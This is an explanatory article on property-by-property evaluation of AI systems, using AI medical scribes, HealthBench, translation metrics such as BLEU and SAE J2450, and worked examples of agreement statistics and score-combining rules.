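# Testing AI systems property by property against trusted reference judgements

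## What it means to test a system one property at a time

In property-by-property evaluation, evaluators score an AI system's output separately on each quality that matters for its use, such as accuracy, completeness, safety or tone, and compare those scores with judgements they have reason to trust. The common alternative is to give the output one overall mark. Property-by-property evaluation is older than modern AI. In a 1966 American study of machine translation, trained judges rated sentences for intelligibility on one scale and for fidelity to the original on another.

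The AI scribe is a convenient example for learning the vocabulary. It is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks and signs.

### Items, dimensions and profiles

An *item* is one thing to judge. For a scribe the obvious item is one note, but evaluators can also use one sentence, and the choice changes the numbers. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025). Doctors found hallucinations (statements with no basis in the consultation) in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Annotators have to count omissions against the transcript because an omission leaves no sentence in the note to mark. Because the two percentages have different denominators,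 they don't show which fault is more common in a typical note.

A *dimension* is one property of an item that evaluators score separately. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of products for primary care, has seven dimensions for notes: accuracy, comprehensiveness, care plan, organisation, comprehension, conciseness and usefulness. Each has a written description and a 3-point scale. A dimension can also be a yes-or-no check. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians recorded whether each draft had accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations or biased language.

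A *reference judgement* is a judgement that evaluators treat as correct and compare with other judgements of the same item. If a senior physician checks a note against the transcript and concludes that the note contains an invented allergy, that conclusion can be the reference judgement for the note's accuracy. Evaluators choose to treat it as correct, though the physician may be wrong.

An *aggregate score* is one number that combines results across dimensions, items, or both. A *profile* lists a system's score on each dimension. A hospital trial on Australia's Gold Coast reported both for the same notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) ran a scribe silently in five outpatient clinics. One senior clinician on the project team, with a verbatim transcript at hand, then scored 18 of its notes and the 18 notes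 that clinicians had written for the same consultations. The scale was a modified PDQI-9, a rating instrument for medical notes, with up to 5 points on each of eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Clinicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Useful | 4.33 | 4.61 |
| Organised | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Comprehensible | 4.33 | 4.56 |
| Succinct | 4.17 | 4.61 |
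| Synthesised | 4.28 | 4.50 |
| Internally consistent | 4.78 | 4.89 |
| Total (of 40) | 34.56 | 37.06 |

The bottom row is the aggregate score and the eight rows above it are the profile. The AI notes score 2.5 points higher on the total but lower on accuracy. The accuracy gap is too small to rely on, since it comes to about three rating points spread over eighteen notes, all from one reader. But it is still an example of how a system can score higher overall and lower on one property.

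"At least one fault" is an aggregate, just as a sum or an average is. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, a press report, covers tests of 20 AI scribe products whose vendors the Canadian province had approved. All 20 showed some problem with accuracy or completeness in at least one of two simulated consultations. (The summary of the audit itself, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), reports inaccuracies at "most" of the vendors.) A buyer can't choose between products on a verdict that is the same for all of them. The breakdown is more useful: nine hallucinated patient information, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details. These counts total 38, so many products failed in more than one way. Each product was tested on only two consultations, and a third might have changed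 which faults several of them showed.

### Three comparisons that look alike

Evaluators make three different comparisons, and people who report the results often run them together.

One comparison is between a system's output and a reference answer, meaning a text that somebody regards as a good version of what the system should have produced. Memon and colleagues used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, to compare 21 raw scribe notes with the final records that clinicians had made from them, and found an average overlap of 58%. Specialties that rely on long patient histories scored lower because clinicians there add material from old records that nobody mentions aloud during the visit. A low overlap in endocrinology, for example, partly reflects how that specialty works. Word overlap also counts each changed word equally, however much the change matters. In one pair of treatment plans, a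 clinician changed "permanently" to "indefinitely" and added an instruction to continue amoxicillin daily until surgery, and both edits lower the score.

The classic single number of this kind is BLEU, which IBM researchers developed in 2001 for machine translation. For runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words, a program finds the share of runs in the machine's text that also occur in a professional reference translation. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference. Papineni (2002) treats single-word matches as a measure of adequacy (how much of the content came through) and longer matches as a measure of fluency, so BLEU merges two properties into one score. Papineni also conceded that a translation has "no single gold standard", since many correct versions differ in wording.

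Suppose the reference for a scribe's sentence is "no known allergy to penicillin". The draft "known allergy to penicillin" reverses the meaning but scores about 0.78 on BLEU, because every run of words in it appears in the reference and it loses points only for being short. The draft "patient reports no penicillin allergy" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no two-word run with the reference. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, which dilutes cases like these, and it has done better at that level. Doddington (2002) found a very strong correlation between BLEU and human assessments across machine translation systems, though a much smaller one across professional translators. However, kaitchup's blog post *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* describes a 2022 experiment by Freitag and colleagues in which translations that people rated significantly better scored 8.9 BLEU points lower.

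A different comparison, between a score and an expert's score for the same item, tests the scoring method. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. This is evidence that the checker works well, but it doesn't measure the quality of the summaries, because a checker can agree perfectly with clinicians about bad summaries.

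The remaining comparison is between one system and another, or between a system and people doing the same job. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and human clinicians wrote notes from the same recorded visits, some with background noise or speech muffled by face masks. Fox and colleagues, who also discuss the study, report that it used five cases, eighteen human note-takers and thirty blinded raters. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes on every dimension of a modified PDQI-9. Memon and colleagues also used a modified PDQI-9 and found nearly the reverse. Both results can be right, because the studies used different products, cases and raters. A ranking of systems holds for the items and raters that produced it, and applying it to others requires further argument.

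The word "gold" adds to the confusion, because it can describe something other than the reference judgements. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study of the vendor Suki's scribe, medical experts wrote "Gold" notes for 97 patient visits. Two expert evaluators then scored each AI note and each Gold note on the same scale, for a total of 388 evaluations. These scores were the reference judgements, and the researchers did not measure how close the AI notes came to the Gold notes.

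### Measuring agreement on one dimension

Suppose experts compare 100 scribe notes with the recordings and find an unsupported statement in 10 of them. An automatic checker flags 5 of the same 100 notes, including 4 of the 10 that the experts faulted. Every measure below is calculated from these counts.

| | Experts: unsupported statement | Experts: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the note | 4 | 1 | 5 |
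| Checker does not flag it | 6 | 89 | 95 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of notes on which the checker and the experts reach the same verdict, here (4 + 89) / 100 = 93%. Most notes are clean, so a checker that never flags anything would still be 90% accurate.

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the checker flags, here 4 / 10 = 40%. It is used to estimate how many bad notes the checker will miss, and in this test it missed six out of ten. Because the estimate is based on only ten bad notes, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. This problem is common when faults are rare, since even a fairly large test set can contain very few faulty notes.

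Specificity is the share of faultless notes that the checker does not flag, which here is 89 / 90, or 98.9%. It matters to whoever has to deal with the false alarms.

People easily confuse sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right, which here is 4 / 5 = 80%. A precise instrument can still miss errors, as Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes shows. A panel of AI models upheld or refused candidate errors, and then a physician, one of the paper's authors, judged a sample blind. The physician confirmed 20 of the 21 errors that the panel had upheld, a precision of 95.2%, but also judged all nine of the refused candidates in the sample to be genuine failures. Those nine came from refusals that the panel itself had rated important, so they can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

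Kappa corrects the accuracy figure for agreement that would arise by chance. Write P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement to expect if the checker and the experts had each handed out the same number of flags at random:

- Both flag a note by chance: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.
- Both pass a note by chance: 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
- P_e = 0.005 + 0.855 = 0.86, and P_o = 0.93.
- Kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.50.

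The checker's agreement is therefore halfway between chance and perfect. The checker that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, as it should. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, but the labels are conventions and don't reflect how much a missed error harms a patient.

None of these figures can replace the table on its own. A second checker that flags 15 notes, 9 of them correctly, also makes seven mistakes in a hundred. Its accuracy is again 93%, but its sensitivity is 90% and its kappa is 0.68. Accuracy and precision also depend on how common faults are, even when the checker stays the same. If the original checker kept its sensitivity and specificity at a clinic where only 20 notes in 1,000 have a fault, it would catch 8 faults and raise about 11 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise from 93% to 97.7%, while its precision would fall from 80%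 to about 42%.

### Correlation, and why it is not agreement

Many dimensions have graded scores, and for these evaluators often report a correlation. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. For scores x and y on the same items, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ].

The formula for r subtracts each rater's own average, which removes any constant difference between the raters. Suppose one physician scores five notes 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter colleague scores them 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Their deviations from their own averages (3.6 and 2.6) are identical, so r is exactly 1, even though they gave no note the same score. Kappa for the pair is −0.25, which is worse than chance. Plain kappa counts a one-point difference as full disagreement, while weighted versions count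 it as partial agreement. If the clinic sends back every note that scores below 3, the first physician returns one note and the second returns two.

Correlation is the right measure when only the order of the items matters, as when choosing the best of several drafts, but not when scores are compared with a pass mark or used to calculate a fault rate.

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested how much the distinction between correlation and agreement matters in practice. They had 54 AI judges, language models that score other systems' output, rate 1,994 answers that three human experts had also rated. As an illustration, they describe a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The measured differences were smaller. Of the 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus,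 but nine of those 36 failed a test of whether they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A check on correlation alone would have passed these nine, although their kappas, between 0.71 and 0.75, were not far below the 0.80 between humans.

A very low correlation between raters is a problem however strict each rater is. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two raters scored 220 emergency department notes with the PDQI-9, from which the Gold Coast trial's scale was derived. Their scores correlated at 0.07, so one rater's score for a note was almost no guide to the other's. This is a reason for caution about any profile that comes from a single reader.

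A score can also vary widely with the standard applied. Fox and colleagues kept the reviewing models, the evidence and every setting the same and changed only the instruction. The reviewers upheld 9.3% of 1,295 candidate errors when told to refute every one they defensibly could, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction.

### The argument for separate scores

The argument for testing one property at a time has four premises. Its conclusion is that anyone who has to act on a test of an AI system should have the system's profile, a separate score for each property, with each score checked against a trusted judgement of that property.

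1. Systems differ across properties. A scribe can be good at leaving nothing out and poor at keeping inventions out, and a rival product can have the opposite weakness.
2. A combined score loses the difference. Many profiles add up to the same total, and nobody can work back from the total to the profile.
3. Decisions depend on the difference. A hospital choosing a scribe, a clinician deciding which part of a draft to reread and a developer deciding what to repair would act differently if they knew which property was weak.
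4. A trustworthy reference exists for each property. For every dimension in the profile, somebody can supply judgements that are sound enough to check the scores against. Without them evaluators can still print a separate number for each property, but they have no way to find out whether it is right.

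## What a single combined score leaves out

The case for separate scores depends on whether a combined score hides differences between systems and whether those differences would change someone's decision. A combined score can hide differences because two systems with different scores on individual properties can have the same average. The evidence on how often this changes a decision is mixed.

### Compensation

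For example, two systems might be scored from 0 to 100 on four dimensions. System A scores 80 on all four, and System B scores 100, 100, 100 and 20. Both have a mean of 80 because of *compensation*: B scores 60 points more than A in total on the first three dimensions, which offsets the 60 fewer it scores on the fourth. If the 20 is for accuracy and the 100s are for layout, brevity and completeness, no clinic should use B to write notes, but the mean doesn't show this problem.

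Something similar occurs in published results. OpenAI reported how several of its models scored on HealthBench, its set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. It also reported their error rates on parts of the set. Two of the models compare as follows.

| | o3 | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Overall HealthBench score (higher is better) | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| Inaccuracies on challenging conversations | 12.9% | 3.6% |
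| Errors in high-stakes situations | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Failures to adjust for global health context | 6.2% | 5.3% |

The model with the higher overall score also has the higher error rate on all three measures. The gap in the last row is small, but on challenging conversations o3 was inaccurate more than three times as often as the other model. A buyer who cared mainly about false statements and read only the top row would pick the model that makes more of them.

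Letting a high score offset a low one is sometimes legitimate, because one ability can stand in for another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on ten cognitive domains and averages the results. It gives GPT-5 an overall 57%, although current models score near 0% on storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage still collects nine points out of 100 for its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Developers work around the missing memory by feeding the model very long inputs. This makes up for part of the weakness, but an average treats the weakness as fully offset. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns against mistaking them for breadth.

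### Case mix

An aggregate can also put two systems in the wrong order when they have worked on different cases.

| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| System Y | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

X does better than Y on both easy and hard cases, yet it trails by 18 points overall because four-fifths of its cases were hard and four-fifths of Y's were easy. The British statistician Edward Simpson described this effect in 1951, and it is now called Simpson's paradox, though *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that it involves no contradiction. The totals compare groups with different mixes of easy and hard cases. The usual fix is to apply each system's success rates to the same mix. On a mix of half easy and half hard cases, X would get 70% right and Y 62.5%.

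This reversal is a risk in field data, but it can't happen on a benchmark where every system answers every question, since the mix of questions is then the same for all. A hospital that sends its longest and noisiest consultations to its better scribe may well record more errors for that scribe. Leaderboards with missing results have a related problem. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that when a ranking gives each benchmark a fixed weight but some models lack results, the remaining benchmarks count for more in those models' averages. Two models' averages can then weight the same benchmarks differently under what looks like one rule.

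Models given the same questions get different ones right, so their mix of correct and incorrect answers can still differ. This matters for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared pairs of models to find cases where controlling for accuracy changed which model was better calibrated. These reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 0.1 of each other. Beyond 0.1, a wider gap had no consistent effect.

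Pooling can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such spillover. When the researchers split the results by context, they found significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

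Splitting the results isn't always an improvement, however. Suppose a scribe's poor microphone software garbles clear consultations. Comparing scribes separately on clear and garbled recordings would then excuse that scribe for its own fault. Adjusting for the mix of recordings is right only when something outside the system caused it. The same choice arises with AI agents, whose results depend partly on the software around the model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), statistical estimates that removed the effects of task difficulty and of that software, benchmark by benchmark, gave rankings that matched the raw ones less well. The paper does not treat the mismatch as proof that either ranking is wrong. A buyer who will get the model and the software together wants to know how they perform together.

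### Weights that people choose

Any weighted total depends on a judgement about how much each dimension matters. Suppose scribe P scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for completeness, and scribe Q scores 75 and 90. With equal weights, Q wins by 82.5 to 80. If accuracy has weight w and completeness 1 − w, P's total is 70 + 20w and Q's is 90 − 15w, so P wins when w is above about 0.57. A buyer who puts 60% of the weight on accuracy therefore gets a different winner from one who puts 50% on it. If P scored lower on both dimensions, though, it would lose whatever the weights.

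Several benchmark teams have checked how much the choice of weights affects real rankings. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1, which puts Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, GPT-5.6 Sol wins by 0.619 to 0.608. The benchmark's creators published totals under three weightings, so a reader can solve for the separate scores. Gemini is ahead on business results (0.440 against 0.398) and GPT-5.6 Sol on reliability (about 0.80 against 0.72), so a shop owner's choice between them depends on which matters more.

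The top four models on the same benchmark kept their places under all three weightings. They rank in the same order on business and on reliability, so shifting weight from one to the other can't reorder them.

*HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that simulate hands at work, reports a similar pattern. Its published score gives six categories equal weight. When its creators varied each weight from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value, the overall leader stayed first and no model moved more than three places. The rank correlation with the published order (1 means an identical order) never fell below 0.909. On the subset of simulated hands, though, removing just one category, memory consistency, changed the leader.

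So weights matter most for closely matched models with opposite strengths. For a benchmark with three categories, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) plots every possible set of weights as a point in a triangle. Each point is coloured by the model that scores highest with those weights, or left grey where the top two are too close to separate. In the paper's image recognition example, a model called Rotation scores highest wherever structured images carry a heavy weight, while two other models are indistinguishable over much of the triangle.

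### Weights that nobody chose

The number of dimensions given to each property can also weight a total without anybody choosing the weights. On the scale from the Gold Coast scribe trial, three of the eight dimensions (organised, comprehensible and succinct) concern presentation, and only one is called accurate. Those three account for 1.45 of the 2.5 points by which the AI notes outscored the clinicians' notes. Accuracy would still need about 17 times the weight of each other dimension for the clinicians' notes to come out ahead.

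If two tasks in a benchmark are near-duplicates, the skill they test counts twice in the combined score. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) observes that benchmark designers typically choose task weights arbitrarily, and proposes a formula that makes similar tasks share weight.

The number of items in each category also acts as a weight in a combined score. LMArena is a website where people vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. For a simulation using LMArena data, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) ranked models separately for each category of prompt. Three different models came first among five categories with estimated shares of 4% to 17%. Which of them leads an overall ranking therefore depends partly on what visitors ask about.

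In medicine, the rare categories may matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a reanalysis of HealthBench by the research organisation RAND, identified 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000. The figures below are calculated from the percentages it gives for the make-up of this group.

| Topic | Share of mental health conversations | Number of conversations |
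|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

If a model's scores on all 15 suicidal-crisis conversations dropped from full marks to zero, its average over the 5,000 conversations would fall by 0.3 percentage points. Its mental health average would fall by 4.5 points, which is easier to notice but still easy to mistake for generally mediocre performance.

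In a stratified sample of 500 conversations, mental health averages differed only slightly from overall averages, by −0.034 to +0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sample kept the benchmark's proportions, only about 33 of the conversations concerned mental health, and differences of this size could be chance. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence that models do worse on mental health than elsewhere. It is stronger evidence that coverage is thin, since a separate score for psychosis would come from only three conversations. A model that handled all three well could still fail in more than half of such conversations (the 95% upper limit is 63%). With 15 successes out of 15, the upper limit is 18%. Breaking down the score reveals this gap in coverage, and filling it requires new test cases.

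*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defined mental health more broadly. Three clinicians reviewed candidate conversations and kept 610, of which 112 concerned perinatal mental health and 19 concerned suicidality or self-harm. Models' scores on this subset were close to their overall HealthBench scores, where developers had published them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 0.527 on the subset and 0.52 overall. The top five of the 20 models were statistically tied. On these results, ranking models by their mental health average instead of their overall average changes little.

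In the same study, some newer models scored lower than older ones, which is a warning for anyone who upgrades automatically. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 (0.591 against 0.620), and Kimi K3 lower than Kimi K2.6 (0.568 against 0.627), although Flathers and colleagues describe both model families as gaining on general benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, but the difference is too small to rely on.

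The spread of scores on each property also affects how much that property counts in the combined score, though less visibly. If every candidate in an exam scores between 68 and 72 in French and between 30 and 90 in mathematics, a total that gives the subjects equal weight will still rank the candidates almost entirely by mathematics.

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared machine translation systems on adequacy (how well the meaning came through) and fluency (grammar and naturalness). They used five sets of translations from the 2023 and 2024 rounds of WMT, a recurring evaluation campaign in which expert annotators mark each error by type and severity. Each system's total score is the sum of its error penalties, which they split into adequacy and fluency penalties. When they compared the systems two at a time, adequacy and fluency favoured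 different systems in 133 of 463 pairs (26% to 33%, depending on the set). In those pairs, the total ranked the systems the same way as adequacy 86% of the time.

The combined score adds the penalties for adequacy and fluency. Adequacy scores varied more between systems, with an average variance of 0.36 against 0.12 for fluency, so a difference in adequacy usually outweighed a difference in fluency. Shayegh and colleagues distinguish two causes. One is that the annotation scheme may penalise errors of meaning more heavily, which reflects a deliberate judgement about what matters. The other is that the systems that took part happened to differ more in adequacy.

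To reduce the accidental part, the researchers built artificial systems from the real translations. The first system took the most adequate translation available for every sentence, the second took the next most adequate, and so on. They built a matching set ordered by fluency. This changed the ranking of automatic metrics, the programs developers use to score translations. On the original systems, a metric called CometKiwi 22 XXL agreed with the human total on the order of 88.9% of pairs, which put it first of 13. The researchers' own version of MetricX came seventh with 86.2%. On the artificial systems, MetricX rose to third with 83.3% and CometKiwi fell to seventh with 80.5%.

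Nobody translates with these artificial systems, and the researchers take no position on the right balance. For a medicine leaflet, adequacy ought to matter most. Still, developers choose metrics by how well they agree with such combined scores and then improve their systems against those metrics, so which systems happened to enter a competition can affect what later systems are good at.

### Rules for combining scores

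The mean is one of several ways to combine scores into a single number, and each way treats trade-offs between properties differently. Systems A and B, which have equal means, illustrate the difference.

| Rule | System A (80, 80, 80, 80) | System B (100, 100, 100, 20) | Assumption about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 | A point gained anywhere cancels a point lost anywhere else |
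| Geometric mean | 80 | 67 | Doubling one score cancels halving another |
| Minimum | 80 | 20 | No strength makes up for the weakest dimension |
| Pass mark of 50 on each dimension | Pass | Fail | Nothing makes up for a score below the mark, and points above it don't matter |
| No combination | Four scores | Four scores | The reader decides |

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one mathematical family. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean with exponent p is

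M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p).

When p is 1, the result is the ordinary mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1 (50 for system B), and approaches the minimum as p goes to negative infinity. As p decreases, a high score on one property does less to offset a low score on another.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this family to the ten-domain profile of GPT-5. The ordinary mean is 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with one hundredth would raise the result from 16% to about 40%. His preferred measure averages M(p) over exponents from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24%. This measure is stricter than the ordinary mean, but a reader still can't tell from the score that the problem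 is memory.

A geometric mean also tolerates more weakness than people may expect. A system with three scores of 100 needs only 41 on the fourth to reach a geometric mean of 80.

The minimum makes sense where one failure is enough to do harm. HealthBench has a similar measure for responses instead of dimensions, which, according to the news site The Decoder, shows how good the least helpful response is. But measurement noise tends to pull the minimum down. Suppose a system's true score is 80 on each of four dimensions, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The mean of the four measurements will centre on 80, but their minimum will centre on about 75, because it is always the lowest of the four. Developers also get no credit for improving anything except the weakest dimension.

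When each property has its own pass mark, an adequate system can fail through measurement error alone. If it has a 5% chance of falling below each of eight marks this way, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one of them 34% of the time.

Keeping the scores separate avoids all these assumptions but leaves many comparisons unsettled. One system clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Even with just two dimensions, adequacy and fluency, more than a quarter of the translation pairs have no winner by this test. The Gold Coast comparison has no winner either, because the AI notes scored higher on seven dimensions but lower on accuracy.

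In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) designed a combined score to reward balance. They gave 21 language models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves from differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the symptoms) to tests, then to a final diagnosis and its management, and includes some miscellaneous questions. The models had to select every correct option from a list. They went through each case three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the Manual's answers.

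The score, PrIME-LLM, comes from a radar chart. Each of the five kinds of question has an axis, a model's accuracies form a polygon, and the score is the polygon's area as a share of the largest possible area. For accuracies a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, this works out as

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

PrIME-LLM scores varied more across the models (0.64 to 0.78) than overall accuracy did (0.81 to 0.90), mostly because of how the score is calculated. A model with the same accuracy a on every axis scores a², and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. Rao and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that accuracy obscures important differences, but the two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

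The area also does not always favour balanced models. Consider a model with three accuracies of 1 and two of 0.2, a mean of 0.68. If the two weak axes are neighbours on the chart, the model scores 0.49, more than the 0.46 of a model with the same mean and five equal accuracies. If a strong axis separates them, it scores 0.36. The order of the axes is a layout choice, but here it determines whether the same imbalance raises or lowers the score.

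Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model included every correct option and excluded every wrong one. On this strict count, the models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but usually got the final diagnosis right. An overall accuracy above 0.81 doesn't show this difference, but the separate scores do. Accuracy can be this high despite the failures if it includes credit for partly correct answers. For example, a model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time will get all ten right only about 20% of the time.

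The strict count has no human comparison, so it can't show whether doctors would do better under the same rule. The researchers ran the models without optional reasoning modes or web search, which may have lowered the results. But the contrast between the stages holds within the same models and conditions.

A hospital could rank the 21 models on overall accuracy and lose little when choosing among them, but it would lose a great deal by relying on that score to decide what a model should be allowed to do. The profile supports using a model to check a nearly settled diagnosis much more than asking it which conditions to consider first. Rao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting such models to low-uncertainty tasks under a clinician's supervision. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) also want tests to cover clinical reasoning, the safety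 of the process and the use of resources, as well as final outputs.

### The case for a single number

A combined score is usually less noisy than the separate scores in a profile, because averaging many measurements cancels part of their error and each separate score usually comes from fewer observations. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, Kimi K2.6's 95% confidence interval is 0.606 to 0.647 on all 610 mental health conversations and 0.366 to 0.453, about twice as wide, on the 119 hardest. A buyer who compares two products on a dozen such scores will find some differences that are only noise, and a vendor can advertise whichever score came out best.

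The rankings above are also more stable than they might seem, given that high scores on some dimensions can offset low scores on others. Reweighting *StoreBench* reordered only closely spaced models in the middle, and the overall leader on *HandWorldBench* stayed the same. One likely reason is that systems that do well on one dimension tend to do well on others. Where that is true, the combined score leaves out little that would help someone choose between systems.

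Another merit of a published formula is that people can dispute it. Anyone who thinks 0.2 is too little weight for reliability in a shop can say so and recalculate. A committee that picks a product after reading a profile also weighs the dimensions against each other, but its weights are unstated, may differ between members, and may shift to favour a preferred product.

Evaluators can keep this openness without imposing one set of weights on everybody. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interactive leaderboard on which users choose and weight groups of prompts and watch the ranking change. Its user study was qualitative, so it only tentatively supports the idea that this helps people reason about their own needs. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) models a benchmark mathematically as a set of separate scores and a set of weightings that users may request. An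 ordinary leaderboard is the special case with only one permitted weighting.

Somebody has to choose one scribe to buy or one model to deploy, and any consistent way of choosing ranks the candidates. A hospital could set a pass mark for accuracy, discard the products that clearly fall below it, and rank the rest by weights it has announced in advance. It needs the separate scores to do this, since it can't tell from a vendor's total alone which products to discard.

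## How the properties to be scored are chosen and defined

Before a hospital can set a pass mark for accuracy, someone has to decide to score accuracy separately and define which faults count against it. Evaluators can choose properties using a theory of the task, a list of errors found in earlier work, or advice from experts who know which factors matter to a decision. Many schemes combine these sources because each tends to miss something.

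### Theories, catalogues and experts

A theory of the task defines what good work consists of. Schütz (1999), in *Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects*, used one for translated car-repair instructions. He named five quality factors (terminology, grammar, style, content and structure) and applied five criteria to each, including accuracy, consistency and understandability. The 25 combinations can cover properties that nobody has complained about yet. But a rater can't mark "consistency of content" without knowing what an inconsistency looks like, and a theory doesn't show which faults are common. For the marking, Schütz used eight classes of error, six of which he took or adapted from an existing list.

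When the properties come from a catalogue of observed errors, raters know what to look for, because every entry is a fault that somebody has seen. But the catalogue misses faults that nobody has recorded, which is a problem when a new kind of system fails in new ways. It also measures quality poorly, since a text can have none of the listed errors and still be hard to use.

Experts can name the properties that would change a decision. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, worked with legal experts on a rubric for summaries of court cases. It covers the cause of action, the statutory or constitutional basis of the claim and the remedy sought, because lawyers need all three. But writing the rubric took more than ten hours of expert time, and experts may overlook faults that their colleagues rarely commit. A physician listing what matters in a clinical note might not think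 to include "describes an examination that never happened", although an AI scribe can make that mistake.

### Error catalogues for translation

In 1997 the Society of Automotive Engineers, now SAE International, set up a task force so that car makers could compare the quality of the translated service information they were buying. Its standard, J2450, first came out in 2001, and SAE International's *Translation Quality Metric* (2016) is a later edition. An evaluator assigns each error to one of seven categories (wrong term, syntax, omission, word structure or agreement, misspelling, punctuation, and miscellaneous) and marks it as serious or minor. Each combination of category and severity has a set number of points. EC Innovations' *J2450*, a translation company's guide, gives 5 points for a serious wrong term and 2 for a minor one. The evaluator divides the total points by the number of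 words in the source text, so a lower score is better. A 500-word repair procedure with two serious and three minor wrong terms, and no other errors, scores (2 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 500 = 0.032.

If an error fits two categories, the evaluator uses whichever comes first in the list, according to Milestone Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450*. This makes evaluators more consistent, but the order of the list then affects the profile.

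J2450 doesn't cover style, so SAE International considers it unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing material. Schütz complained more broadly that the 1999 draft dealt only with syntax and not with meaning. One of his examples, taken from the task force's document, is the English verb "replace". In French it can be *replacer* (put back) or *remplacer* (fit a new one), and a mechanic who reads the wrong verb may refit a worn part. Both verbs are correctly spelt and grammatical, so only someone who understands the repair can spot the mistake. The complaint is somewhat overstated, because an evaluator who spots the mistake can record it as a wrong term, and Schütz accepted that the task force intended that category to cover such errors.

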